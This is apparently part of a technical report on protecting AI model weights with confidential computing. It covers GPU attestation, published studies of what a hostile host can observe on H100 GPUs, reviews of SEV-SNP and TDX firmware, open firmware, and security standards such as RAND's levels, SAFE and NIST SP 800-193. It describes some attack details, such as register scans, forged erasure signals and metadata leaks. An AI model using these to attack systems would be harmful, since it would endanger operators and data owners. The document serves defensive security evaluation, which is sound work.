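| Driver and VBIOS versions | Configuration | Which releases to compare with NVIDIA's lists |
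| Matching measurements | Configuration | The measured firmware and settings have values NVIDIA allows |
| Developer mode | Configuration | A GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA |
| Ready state | Configuration, but outside the report | The driver will accept work |

In full confidential mode, someone has to set the GPU's ready state after attestation, but in developer mode it is already set. A VM that checked only whether the GPU was ready would therefore accept one in developer mode, with its performance counters open. CENSUS's software separately checked that confidential mode was on, that developer mode was off and that the GPU was ready.

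No result in the table shows directly which memory the host can reach. The verifier learns that the card runs NVIDIA-approved firmware with approved settings, and has to infer that this firmware configured the firewall correctly. Measured boot likewise identifies the firmware without showing directly how it configured the hardware.

### The driver that holds the keys

CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the VBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the card, but not the driver code that loads it. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware, pass a check of this report and still interfere with the key agreement.

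The evidence for the driver has to come from the processor. A model provider can include the driver in the VM's initial file system, which the SEV-SNP launch digest covers. The provider can also keep the driver on a disk protected by dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block it reads against known hashes. If the provider puts the root hash on the measured kernel command line, the PSP's report covers the driver indirectly.

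### What the host can read on an H100

Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested the mode on a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 processors and eight H100s. They turned on SEV-SNP and gave one GPU to a confidential VM. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, so the team added code that recorded what the drivers sent to the GPU. The libraries for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, are closed, so the researchers substituted a modified encryption library and logged the calls those libraries made to it.

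The researchers could not observe the firmware on the card, so they pieced together its behaviour from patents, talks and the recorded traffic. Even basic facts remained uncertain, including which processor signs attestation reports. NVIDIA's patents identify it as SEC2, while one of the company's conference talks identifies it as another processor on the same chip.

To test the firewall, the team acted as a hostile host and read the entire 16 MB window of control registers, four bytes at a time. This took about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

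| Response | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The run with the mode off serves as a positive control, so the difference is good evidence that the firewall was working. However, 1,042 locations still returned values with the mode on. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, and the researchers asked the company to explain why these locations stay visible.

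A zero could mean either a hidden register or an address with no register. The scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show whether the host could write to the hidden ones. The 2025 and 2026 papers give identical percentages, which suggests that they describe one experiment rather than two independent ones.

### Six routes between the VM and the GPU

The team then identified six routes that data takes through memory the host can also access, and looked for any data that crossed unprotected.

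| Route | Protection found | What remained exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents | Plaintext headers, which the host can also change |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted contents | Timing that depends on the transfer's size |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Memory shared between processor and GPU | Signed set-up commands, then encrypted work | Queue information for the set-up commands |
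| Erasing of GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves and the completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Keys and encryption calls seen, full route hidden | Unknown |

The headers on the first route let the host follow the GPU's activity. The host might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the headers, although it cannot forge the commands' contents. To test timing, the researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size but not read its contents.

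The completion signals for erasure may matter more. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it sends its "finished" message unprotected. If a host forged that message, the driver might treat old data as erased before the GPU had erased them. The researchers didn't demonstrate this, and the data would still be behind the firewall.

None of the confirmed leaks exposed model weights, but the weights travel by the CUDA route, which the team could examine least. The team saw the CUDA software request keys for the copy engines and call encryption functions, and inferred that the weights must cross in encrypted form. An auditor who controls a test machine could check this more directly by having the VM send the GPU a file with a known pattern while searching the shared memory for that pattern from the host. The auditor would also need to repeat the search with confidential mode off, because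 if it can't find the pattern even then, not finding it with the mode on is weak evidence of encryption.

In 2025, Gu and colleagues reasoned that SEC2 would reject any unsigned command, so they treated tampering with the set-up queue as a denial of service, which the threat model excludes. In 2026, they reclassified the same exposure as a loss of confidentiality and a partial loss of integrity. The evidence hadn't changed, so the new rating reflects a stricter view of what the host should be allowed to see.

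The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences. The 2026 paper contains no reply from NVIDIA. Newer drivers have two separate keys for erasure, but one is still unused. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA may eventually use that key to encrypt those commands.

These findings are only a guide to the example server, because NVIDIA has evidently moved security functions between parts of the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor on Blackwell, whereas another processor does so on Hopper. Someone would have to repeat the experiments on an RTX PRO 6000 to learn whether the findings hold there.

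### The CENSUS study on Google Cloud

In April 2025, the security company CENSUS tested whether a customer could build one chain of evidence covering both the processor and the GPU. It used early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. The attestation steps mostly worked, but CENSUS could not independently verify some of the Google and Intel firmware they relied on, all of it on the processor's side.

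| Component | What CENSUS could verify |
| --- | --- |
| Intel's quoting enclave, which signs TDX quotes | It rebuilt the program from source and got the same hash |
| The VM's own boot image | It predicted one boot register exactly but did not calculate another |
| Google's firmware inside the VM | Google's tool reproduced the measurement, but the source was not available |
| Intel's TDX module | Intel offered no way to rebuild the module and reproduce its hash |

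The field that should identify the TDX module's signer was empty. Intel told CENSUS that this was normal when Intel was the signer. A customer could therefore compare the module's hash with a value from the vendor, but had no independent way to produce that value.

The GPU's firmware has the same weakness as Google's because its code is also closed. This weakness is somewhat smaller inside the example server's VM, because the model provider can build and measure the open-source OVMF itself.

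CENSUS also noted that the evidence depends heavily on Intel's honesty. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could produce a valid quote with false contents, though CENSUS considered this unlikely. During its tests, CENSUS found a non-malicious bug in Intel's online verification service and warned customers to compare the service's signed verdict with the original quote.

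Combining the two kinds of evidence took manual work because Intel's joint check of VM and GPU did not function on Google Cloud. CENSUS wrote its own sequence:

1. The client sends a random number to the VM.
2. The VM creates a certificate and returns it with a TDX quote that contains the number and the certificate's hash.
3. The client checks the quote, then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the VM uses the same certificate.
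4. Software in the VM attests the GPU and returns the result over that connection.
5. The client checks the GPU result against its own policy and uploads the workload.

The GPU check in step 4 is believable only because the client has already verified the software that performs it. The sequence also relies on the certificate's private key staying secret, and Sardar's group raised this reliance as a weakness of attested TLS.

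Version 565 of the NVIDIA driver crashed the VM's kernel, while the deployment guide specified version 550. An operator with this problem may have to keep an old driver even if a newer one fixes a security flaw.

On 16 April, CENSUS sent its first version to Google and Intel for comment. The revision of 25 April corrected errors and added a note about the joint check, but included no response from either company.

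### Where the decryption key waits

CENSUS compared two ways for a confidential VM to obtain the key to its encrypted disk, and the same choice applies to model weights. In the first, an external key broker holds the key and releases it after each successful attestation. In the second, the VM generates its own key and seals it with a virtual TPM, so that only the same VM in the same measured state can recover it.

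The broker needs a network connection, and an outage can stop the service, but its owner can withhold the key as soon as a flaw becomes public. A sealed key works offline, but nobody outside can withdraw it. The broker is the better choice for a model provider whose weights are on a customer's premises, because new attacks on SEV-SNP have appeared several times a year. However, a VM that has already decrypted the weights keeps them until it shuts down, even if the owner withholds the key from then on.

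### Several GPUs in one VM

Large models need several GPUs, which have to exchange data quickly. NVIDIA connects its GPUs with NVLink, which is much faster than PCIe, and with switches called NVSwitches.

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to a single VM. The driver encrypts traffic over PCIe, but the GPUs send data to each other over NVLink in plaintext for speed. Since one VM has all the GPUs and switches, no other VM shares the NVLink connections, but someone who could physically tap them might still read or alter the data. NVIDIA supports this mode only on air-cooled systems with that layout. Eight 80 GB H100s, the kind in Gu's test server, would hold 640 GB, less than the terabytes that RAND gave for frontier models.

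Blackwell is supposed to encrypt NVLink as well. Each pair of GPUs then needs its own key agreement, so eight GPUs need 28. NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 conflict on whether customers could use this. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a current mode with encrypted NVLink and up to eight Blackwell GPUs per VM. The release notes give a limit of one GPU per VM, described as temporary. The release notes are the better guide to what worked then because they list specific driver and firmware versions.

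The one-GPU limit also simplifies the example server. NVIDIA doesn't support direct transfers between GPUs in this mode, and it lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card access GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential computing. If a BlueField-3 read protected GPU memory, that would therefore be clear evidence of a fault. A provider with a model larger than 96 GB would have to divide it among VMs and encrypt the traffic between them in software.

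### Partitions within one GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU among several users. Each partition gets its own computing units, memory and bandwidth. In a confidential setup, each VM would also run its own driver with its own keys.

CENSUS tried to turn MIG on, but the system reported it as unsupported. The cause could have been Google's machine type, the hardware configuration or the driver. CENSUS's account of separate keys therefore describes an intended design that CENSUS did not test. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also cites a 2023 study that challenged MIG's isolation by reverse engineering the GPU's caches of address translations. Until someone tests MIG in confidential mode, a provider with valuable weights should insist on a whole GPU.

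### Direct access to confidential memory

The staging buffer adds delay and exposes the headers and signals that Gu's team found. Trusted I/O would remove the buffer by giving an approved GPU direct access to the VM's private memory.

Adding a GPU to a VM's protected environment relies on three standards. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) authenticates the GPU and sets up keys. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device joins and leaves the protected environment. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic on the PCIe link. When the host assigns a GPU, the processor's trusted component checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the VM. If the VM accepts the GPU, the IOMMU lets the GPU access the VM's private pages. Intel's TDX module controls the address translations for this access, while AMD's IOMMU keeps a secure table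 of device permissions.

The GPU, processor, firmware and drivers must all support the scheme, and any PCIe switch between the processor and GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through.

| Arrangement | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, one GPU per VM | Staging buffer | None | Available |
| Hopper, eight GPUs per VM | Staging buffer | Plaintext NVLink | Available on one system layout |
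| Blackwell, one GPU per VM | Staging buffer | None | Available for the B200 and RTX PRO 6000 |
| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs per VM | Staging buffer or direct | Encrypted NVLink | In the August 2025 white paper but not that month's release notes |
| Trusted I/O on Linux | Direct | Not applicable | First parts in Linux 6.19, February 2026 |

The first parts of TDISP support in Linux cover device authentication and link encryption, and more are planned for later kernels. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. If a product is described as supporting TDISP, the operator should check whether the installed versions use it.

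Trusted I/O would also change what an auditor has to verify. At present, an authenticated GPU has no more access to private memory than a compromised network card. Trusted I/O would give the approved GPU direct access, so the IOMMU would have to distinguish it from every other device, and the VM's owner would have to trust the GPU's closed firmware. Link encryption protects against tapping of the PCIe connection, but it wouldn't stop an attack like BREAKFAST, which switches off the IOMMU's ownership checks.

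### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Confidential inference means running a model so that the machine's operator can't read the weights or the users' data. A paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs compares accelerators that support this natively with accelerators bridged to an enclave, which is a protected environment on the main processor.

In a bridge design, the enclave can attest itself, obtain the key and decrypt the weights, but it then has to send them to an accelerator that has no protected memory. The signed evidence covers only the enclave, and any host software or device that can reach the accelerator's memory could read the weights there. The operator therefore has to secure the host by other means, such as a measured kernel, strict IOMMU tables and a ban on administrator logins. An auditor then needs evidence about the host's firmware and settings,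 which confidential VMs were supposed to make unnecessary.

Researchers have tried to close this gap without a vendor's help. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists several attempts:

| Design | Approach | Limitation or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graviton (2018) | Change the GPU's command processor | Tested only in emulation, because NVIDIA's hardware is closed |
| HIX (2019) | Change the connection between processor and GPU | No protection from hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory |
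| SAGE (2023) | Use an Intel SGX enclave to verify code on the GPU | Depends on a separate enclave on the processor |
| Honeycomb (2023) | Analyse GPU programs before they load | Depends on the analysis catching every forbidden access |

SAGE and Honeycomb don't require hardware changes, so they are more practical for existing machines. But software outside the chip can't add a missing firewall or device key to it. Makers of other accelerators may have an easier task, because researchers have had more freedom to modify those designs than to modify NVIDIA's.

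AWS's Trainium, Google's TPU and AMD's Instinct each need evidence of their own. NVIDIA's certificates, manifests and test results don't apply to them. Nor does an Instinct card gain protection just because it sits in an EPYC server, since SEV-SNP treats it as an untrusted device unless Trusted I/O admits it. Before sending weights to any of these chips, a model provider should get answers to the following questions for the exact model and software version:

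- Does the accelerator sign a report with a key that the operator cannot extract?
- Does the report show whether debugging is off and memory protection is on?
- Can the host, the BMC or another device read the accelerator's memory?
- Does the hardware encrypt the links between accelerators?
- Has anyone outside the company tested these protections, and on which version?

A general claim that a cloud service is "confidential" may cover only the VM on the main processor. A customer who rents the accelerator usually can't attach a test card or read its firmware chip, so they have to rely more on the provider's signed evidence and outside reviews.

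## Source-code reviews, open firmware and security standards

Some outsiders can read closed firmware. Google's security teams reviewed the code behind SEV-SNP once and the code behind TDX twice, with the chip makers' cooperation, and published their findings. Customers who cannot inspect the code themselves have to decide how much to rely on these reviews.

### Google's review of SEV-SNP

In *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review*, Cohen, Forshaw and two colleagues (2022) examined the PSP in third-generation EPYC processors, concentrating on the SEV firmware and its cryptographic library. They worked with AMD's firmware team over several months, reading the source code, testing the hardware and writing fuzzers, programs that feed other software malformed input. They found 19 vulnerabilities, all of which AMD addressed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google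 Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort*.

In one case, a PSP command computed an authentication code over more data than it should have, so the result also depended on bytes an earlier command had left in a shared buffer. The team used this to recover a VM's private memory and part of a key that identifies the platform. The command belonged to an older version of SEV that trusted the hypervisor, but the same firmware also ran SEV-SNP.

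The team also ran a standard set of cryptographic test cases both on the PSP itself and on the source code compiled for an ordinary processor with tools that detect memory errors. The second run showed that the PSP's boot loader could write 24 bytes past the end of a data structure while checking a signature.

The team tested SEV-SNP with a PCIe card that can send its own DMA requests. The team also found that the IOMMU's cached translations survived the start of SEV-SNP because nothing flushed them. Walking the translation tables in memory would not have revealed these old translations.

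Even with this much access, the review did not find every vulnerability. RMPocalypse and Fabricked later turned out to affect the same processor generation. Fabricked relied on how requests travel inside the processor package, which is hard to learn from the PSP's source code alone.

### The first TDX review

*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of TDX that took nine months of 2022, before Intel released it. Intel gave the five reviewers design documents and the source code of the TDX module, which manages confidential VMs, and of the two loaders that install it. The reviewers considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security issues. Intel also made five changes as extra precautions.

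Intel rated the worst issue 9.3 out of 10 for severity. A signed loader mishandled interrupts when returning control to untrusted software, which let that software run its own code with the loader's privileges. The reviewers noted that all Intel modules of this type share the same privileges, so a flaw in an unrelated module could also compromise TDX.

Only two of the ten issues were memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Most were logic errors, which the reviewers attributed to the complexity of Intel's processors and TDX. A memory-safe programming language would not have prevented these logic errors. Because Intel fixed the code before release, the issues never received public vulnerability numbers, so anyone judging TDX by searching a vulnerability database would miss them.

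### What the review could say about hostile UEFI

On an Intel server, a component called MCHECK verifies that the UEFI has configured the machine safely. Among other things, it is supposed to confirm that DMA protection and error correction are on and that no two addresses lead to the same memory cell. Intel therefore had a check for such memory aliases before BadRAM showed that AMD needed one.

Intel delivers MCHECK in encrypted form inside a microcode update, and the reviewers never saw its source code. They also had no microcode, no low-level hardware documentation and no test machine. Intel's engineers described many of the checks, but the reviewers could not verify how well they worked. They were most concerned that MCHECK relied on obscurity for its security, and they urged Intel to publish the code.

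Schlüter and colleagues summarized this review as finding no weakness that a malicious UEFI could exploit, but the reviewers said their search was not comprehensive. They listed the registers that board firmware can reach and looked for any that could affect TDX. The processor has nearly 3,000 registers of one type alone.

They also found that a privileged attacker could turn off the memory's error correction and weaken other memory settings, making Rowhammer bit flips more likely. In one of TDX's two integrity modes, a single bit marks whether a piece of memory belongs to TDX, so flipping that bit could defeat the check. Intel responded by locking these settings before MCHECK runs and having MCHECK verify them.

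Intel fixed another issue by changing its guide for writing board firmware. An honest board maker would follow the new instructions, but an attacker who controls the UEFI could ignore them unless MCHECK or another signed module enforces them.

The review concluded that TDX met "a high security bar". This is good evidence about the reviewed code, but much weaker evidence about protection against a UEFI that deliberately misconfigures the machine, because the main defence against that is MCHECK.

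### The second TDX review

Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed TDX again in the second and third quarters of 2025, as described in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*. The project lasted five months, according to CRN's *Intel*. Version 1.5 of the TDX module had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. The review focused mostly on two new features: live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine, and partitioning, which runs VMs inside a confidential VM.

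This time the five authors had a machine that could run TDX. They found one vulnerability that let the hypervisor fully compromise a confidential VM and four that leaked the TDX module's own memory. All five vulnerabilities were in the latest production release at the time. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed version 1.5 together and listed six vulnerabilities, but Google's team later found a complete break. A clean report from one team is therefore weak evidence that the next team will find nothing.

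Having a machine also helped the team identify a false alarm. The source code appeared to allow a leak through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed. The team tried the attack and it failed, and Intel confirmed that speculation stops at that point.

| | SEV-SNP (2022) | TDX 1.0 (2023) | TDX 1.5 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 4 | 5 | 5 |
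| Duration | Several months | Nine months | About five months |
| Source code | Yes | Yes, except MCHECK and microcode | Yes, except MCHECK |
| Hardware for testing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vulnerabilities | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Other exclusions | Physical attacks, reading of ciphertext | Signing of quotes | Signing of quotes, software that approves migrations |

The counts are a poor way to compare AMD with Intel because the reviews differed in scope, access and length, and covered code at different stages of development.

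Intel's fixes for the five vulnerabilities are in TDX module version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the platform. Intel delayed publication until February 2026 so that cloud providers could test the update and customers could change their attestation policies.

The second review also found a gap in TDX's attestation. If the operator updates the processor's microcode while the server is running, new quotes do not show the change until the operator restarts the enclave that signs them. The VM also receives no signal to request a new quote. A model provider should therefore request fresh quotes at regular intervals, as well as before releasing a key.

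Swidowski's team wanted hosts to be able to switch off unused features for the whole machine and prove it in the attestation report. Currently, a flaw in live migration can threaten customers who never use it. The team also suggested letting other companies write their own TDX modules.

### The Open Compute Project's SAFE programme

Few customers can arrange a review like Google's. According to Microsoft, data-centre companies used to commission separate audits of the same components, and each audit benefited only the company that arranged it. Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, to create a common process called the *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (SAFE). It began as a draft in 2021 and reached version 1.0 in September 2023.

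The device maker hires a security company from an approved list. According to NCC Group's explanation for vendors, every assessment starts with a threat model that guides the rest of the work. The reviewer examines the firmware, the maker fixes problems, and the reviewer tests the fixes. The public result is a short-form report, which the Open Compute Project posts beside the device in its online marketplace.

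IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* describes this report as a signed, machine-readable file in CoRIM, a standard format for reference values. The file lists the maker, the device, the firmware version and hash, and a severity score for each finding. After checking the reviewer's signature, a verifier can use the hash as a reference value. If the device's signed measurement matches the hash, the verifier decides whether the findings are acceptable.

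The hashes have to cover the same data. If a device measures only part of its firmware, or combines several measurements into one value as a TPM does, the hash of the whole image will never match the device's value.

The marketplace calls the listed devices "approved", which could mislead buyers because, as NCC Group stresses, a SAFE review has no pass or fail result. The review only assures buyers that someone examined the firmware in a standard way. The maker also decides whether and when to submit the report, so a device without one may never have had a review, or its maker may still be fixing problems or may have disliked the findings.

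SAFE originally lacked security requirements for specific device types. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion standard, published in January 2026, that supplies them.

SAFE reports cover individual devices, so the owner of the example server would need separate reports for the Dell UEFI, iDRAC, the PSP, the GPUs, the BlueField-3, the other network adapters and the drives. Each report would have to match the installed firmware version. After an urgent security update, the owner may have to choose between reviewed firmware with a known flaw and corrected firmware that nobody outside the vendor has examined.

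### Open firmware and its gaps

Publishing source code lets anyone review it. AMD released the code for SEV in August 2023, the year after Google's review, and presented the release as a chance for customers to examine the technology thoroughly (AMD, 2023). Other projects cover other parts of the boot process.

| Project | What anyone can read | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD's PSP code | The firmware behind SEV-SNP | A file of definitions, and the newer version that researchers found on their test machine |
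| openSIL | AMD's low-level processor setup | Memory initialization and the UEFI's interface to the PSP |
| coreboot | A replacement for the board maker's part of the UEFI | The PSP firmware and AMD's processor setup |
| Caliptra | The design and firmware of a small security block inside a chip | The firmware that runs after it |

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra through the Open Compute Project. It is a root of trust, the part of a chip that other security checks depend on. It measures the chip's first firmware and protects the keys that identify the chip. Its open design lets outsiders check how it makes those measurements, but the firmware it measures can still be closed. A buyer also cannot easily confirm that the circuits in a finished chip match the published design.

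Open firmware projects are also of limited use if the server cannot run them. The public openSIL repositories include files for Turin, the example server's processor generation, but the ASRock board in the Fabricked study still used closed UEFI firmware.

Each board also needs its own coreboot port, because the code must match how the maker connected the devices. If the board accepts only firmware signed by Dell, the owner cannot install a finished port without Dell's help. Similarly, AMD signs the PSP's firmware, so an owner can read the published code but cannot replace AMD's version with a corrected one.

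Caliptra has to be part of the silicon, so no update can add it to an existing chip. A buyer should ask whether the exact processor, GPU or network card contains it, because a company that supports the project can still sell chips without it.

### From source code to the running binary

Source code does not prove what a server runs. The maker could publish one version and ship another, by accident or on purpose. Attestation identifies the binary by its hash, but a reviewer cannot work out that hash from the source code without building the program.

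A reproducible build solves this problem because anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler records the time, a folder name or the order in which it read the files. Developers have to remove these differences and publish the exact versions of their tools.

For signed firmware, the check takes four steps.

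1. An outsider builds the firmware from the reviewed source code.
2. The outsider removes the signature from the maker's download, because only the maker can produce it.
3. The outsider compares the remaining bytes with the new build.
4. The verifier compares the hash of the maker's signed image with the hash in the attestation report.

CENSUS confirmed that the binary of Intel's quoting enclave came from its source code, but could not confirm this for the TDX module. Intel had published the TDX module's source code and Google's reviewers had read it, but customers still had to trust Intel that the shipped binary was built from that code.

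SAFE has the same gap. A reviewer who reads the source code and then copies a hash from the maker's release notes has not shown that the hashed firmware was built from that code. A buyer should ask whether the reviewer built the firmware image independently.

Even a reproducible build doesn't reveal the saved settings on a particular server.

### The case for closed firmware

Makers have reason to keep firmware closed, because published code helps attackers as well as reviewers. Schlüter and colleagues used AMD's published PSP code to find where a VM's debugging permission was stored, which saved them work in building their attack.

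Updates also take a long time to reach servers, which is why Intel delayed publication of the second TDX review. If customers could see changes to the source code, attackers could too, and they might work out a flaw from its fix before most servers had the update. Makers may also want to protect trade secrets or code they license from other companies. That could explain why openSIL omits memory initialization, though AMD may have had other reasons.

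Secrecy has slowed research on Intel's platform, where Schlüter's team gave up its planned study. But the researchers it slowed would have reported a flaw, whereas a government with a large budget could keep going. On AMD's platform, closed UEFI code only delayed the same team. Language models are also making binaries easier to analyse, as Moore's BMC project showed.

Secrecy is therefore easier to justify for a few months than for the life of a product. A maker could let outside reviewers read the code first, fix the flaws they find, and then publish it. Intel did roughly this with the TDX module and its loaders. The case for doing this with MCHECK is stronger, because customers rely on it to catch a hostile UEFI and Google's reviewers twice had to work without its source code.

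### RAND's levels and the SL5 standard

Reviews and open code help establish whether a product deserves trust. Security standards address the operator, who buys, configures and maintains the product. For AI, much of the work on standards goes back to RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND identified 38 ways to attack AI model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers.

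RAND defined its levels by the attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal organizations and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organizations in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations in their top-priority operations |

RAND recommended confidential computing to protect weights while a model is in use. Later attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX suggest that turning it on is far from enough for SL5, where the operator has to assume that the attacker can get a memory interposer and has time to study closed firmware.

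A task force of about 50 people from AI laboratories, government, chip companies and data centres is turning SL5, the highest security level, into a technical standard. It wants American AI laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology states that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that AI may start to automate AI research before anyone reaches it.

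The first revision of the SL5 standard, from 2026, focuses on measures that operators have to plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware purchases and specialist staff. The goal is to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

For firmware, the purchase contract is probably the most important of these. Before buying thousands of servers, an operator can insist on published reference values, source access for an outside reviewer, reproducible builds and a way to lock security settings. The maker has much less reason to agree after delivery. But a contract does not show how a server is configured. An operator could meet every purchasing requirement and still leave the IOMMU in pass-through mode.

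### NIST's firmware guidelines

NIST SP 800-193, which the US standards agency published in 2018, is about keeping firmware intact. It asks for three capabilities:

- protection, so that only authorized updates can change firmware and critical settings;
- detection, so that the machine notices corruption;
- recovery, so that the machine can return to a sound state.

Schlüter and colleagues explain that board makers often implement these guidelines with a separate programmable chip that allows only firmware the maker has signed to start. This would stop an outsider from installing the altered UEFI that Fabricked needs. But SEV-SNP does not communicate with the chip, so the attestation report cannot show whether the board has one. Cloud providers also often design their own boards, so the company that signs the firmware may be the one the customer is worried about.

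The guidelines would not have prevented the fault in CERT's notice VU#382314 either, because the faulty firmware came from the boards' makers and could have been intact.

### Records and tests in NVIDIA's checklist

NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* deals more directly with the daily operation of the example server. It lists what the parties should record for each deployment and who is responsible.

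| Area | Relevant items | Responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware and host software | UEFI version, Secure Boot, IOMMU, processor and GPU confidential modes, GPU firmware, kernel | Server maker or integrator, and platform operator |
| Confidential VM | Image hash and signature, launch command, procedure for recording measurements | Model provider, VM platform owner and platform operator |
| Key release | Policy, key identifiers, verification process, audit records | VM platform provider and the party that releases keys |
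| Validation | Sample key and model, positive and negative tests, expected logs and errors | Server maker or integrator, and solution architects |

Only the last row of the checklist explicitly requires tests, and whoever writes them decides what they cover. An operator could complete the IOMMU entry in the first row by copying `iommu=pt` from the published profile. The entry would accurately record a setting that is still wrong for SEV-SNP.

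The same difference between records and tests runs through the other standards.

| Source | What a document can satisfy | What needs a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | Threat model, scope and short-form report | Retesting of the maker's fixes |
| SL5, first revision | Construction plans, purchase contracts and staffing | Whether the delivered hardware works as the contract requires |
| NIST SP 800-193 | Description of the update and recovery process | Rejection of an unauthorized update, detection of corruption and recovery from it |
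| NVIDIA's checklist | Versions, settings, policies and hashes | Positive and negative tests |

A negative test checks that the system refuses something it should refuse. On the example server, the tester could start a VM with an altered kernel and ask for the sample key. The key service should refuse this request and then release the key to the correct VM as a positive control. The tester could repeat the request with debugging allowed, and with the GPU in developer mode.

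None of these tests checks the host's IOMMU, so the operator should add the access tests with a PCIe card. The checklist also doesn't make the model provider responsible for the host firmware or the validation tests. A provider that distrusts the operator should write its own tests, choose when they run and send its own person to attach the card.
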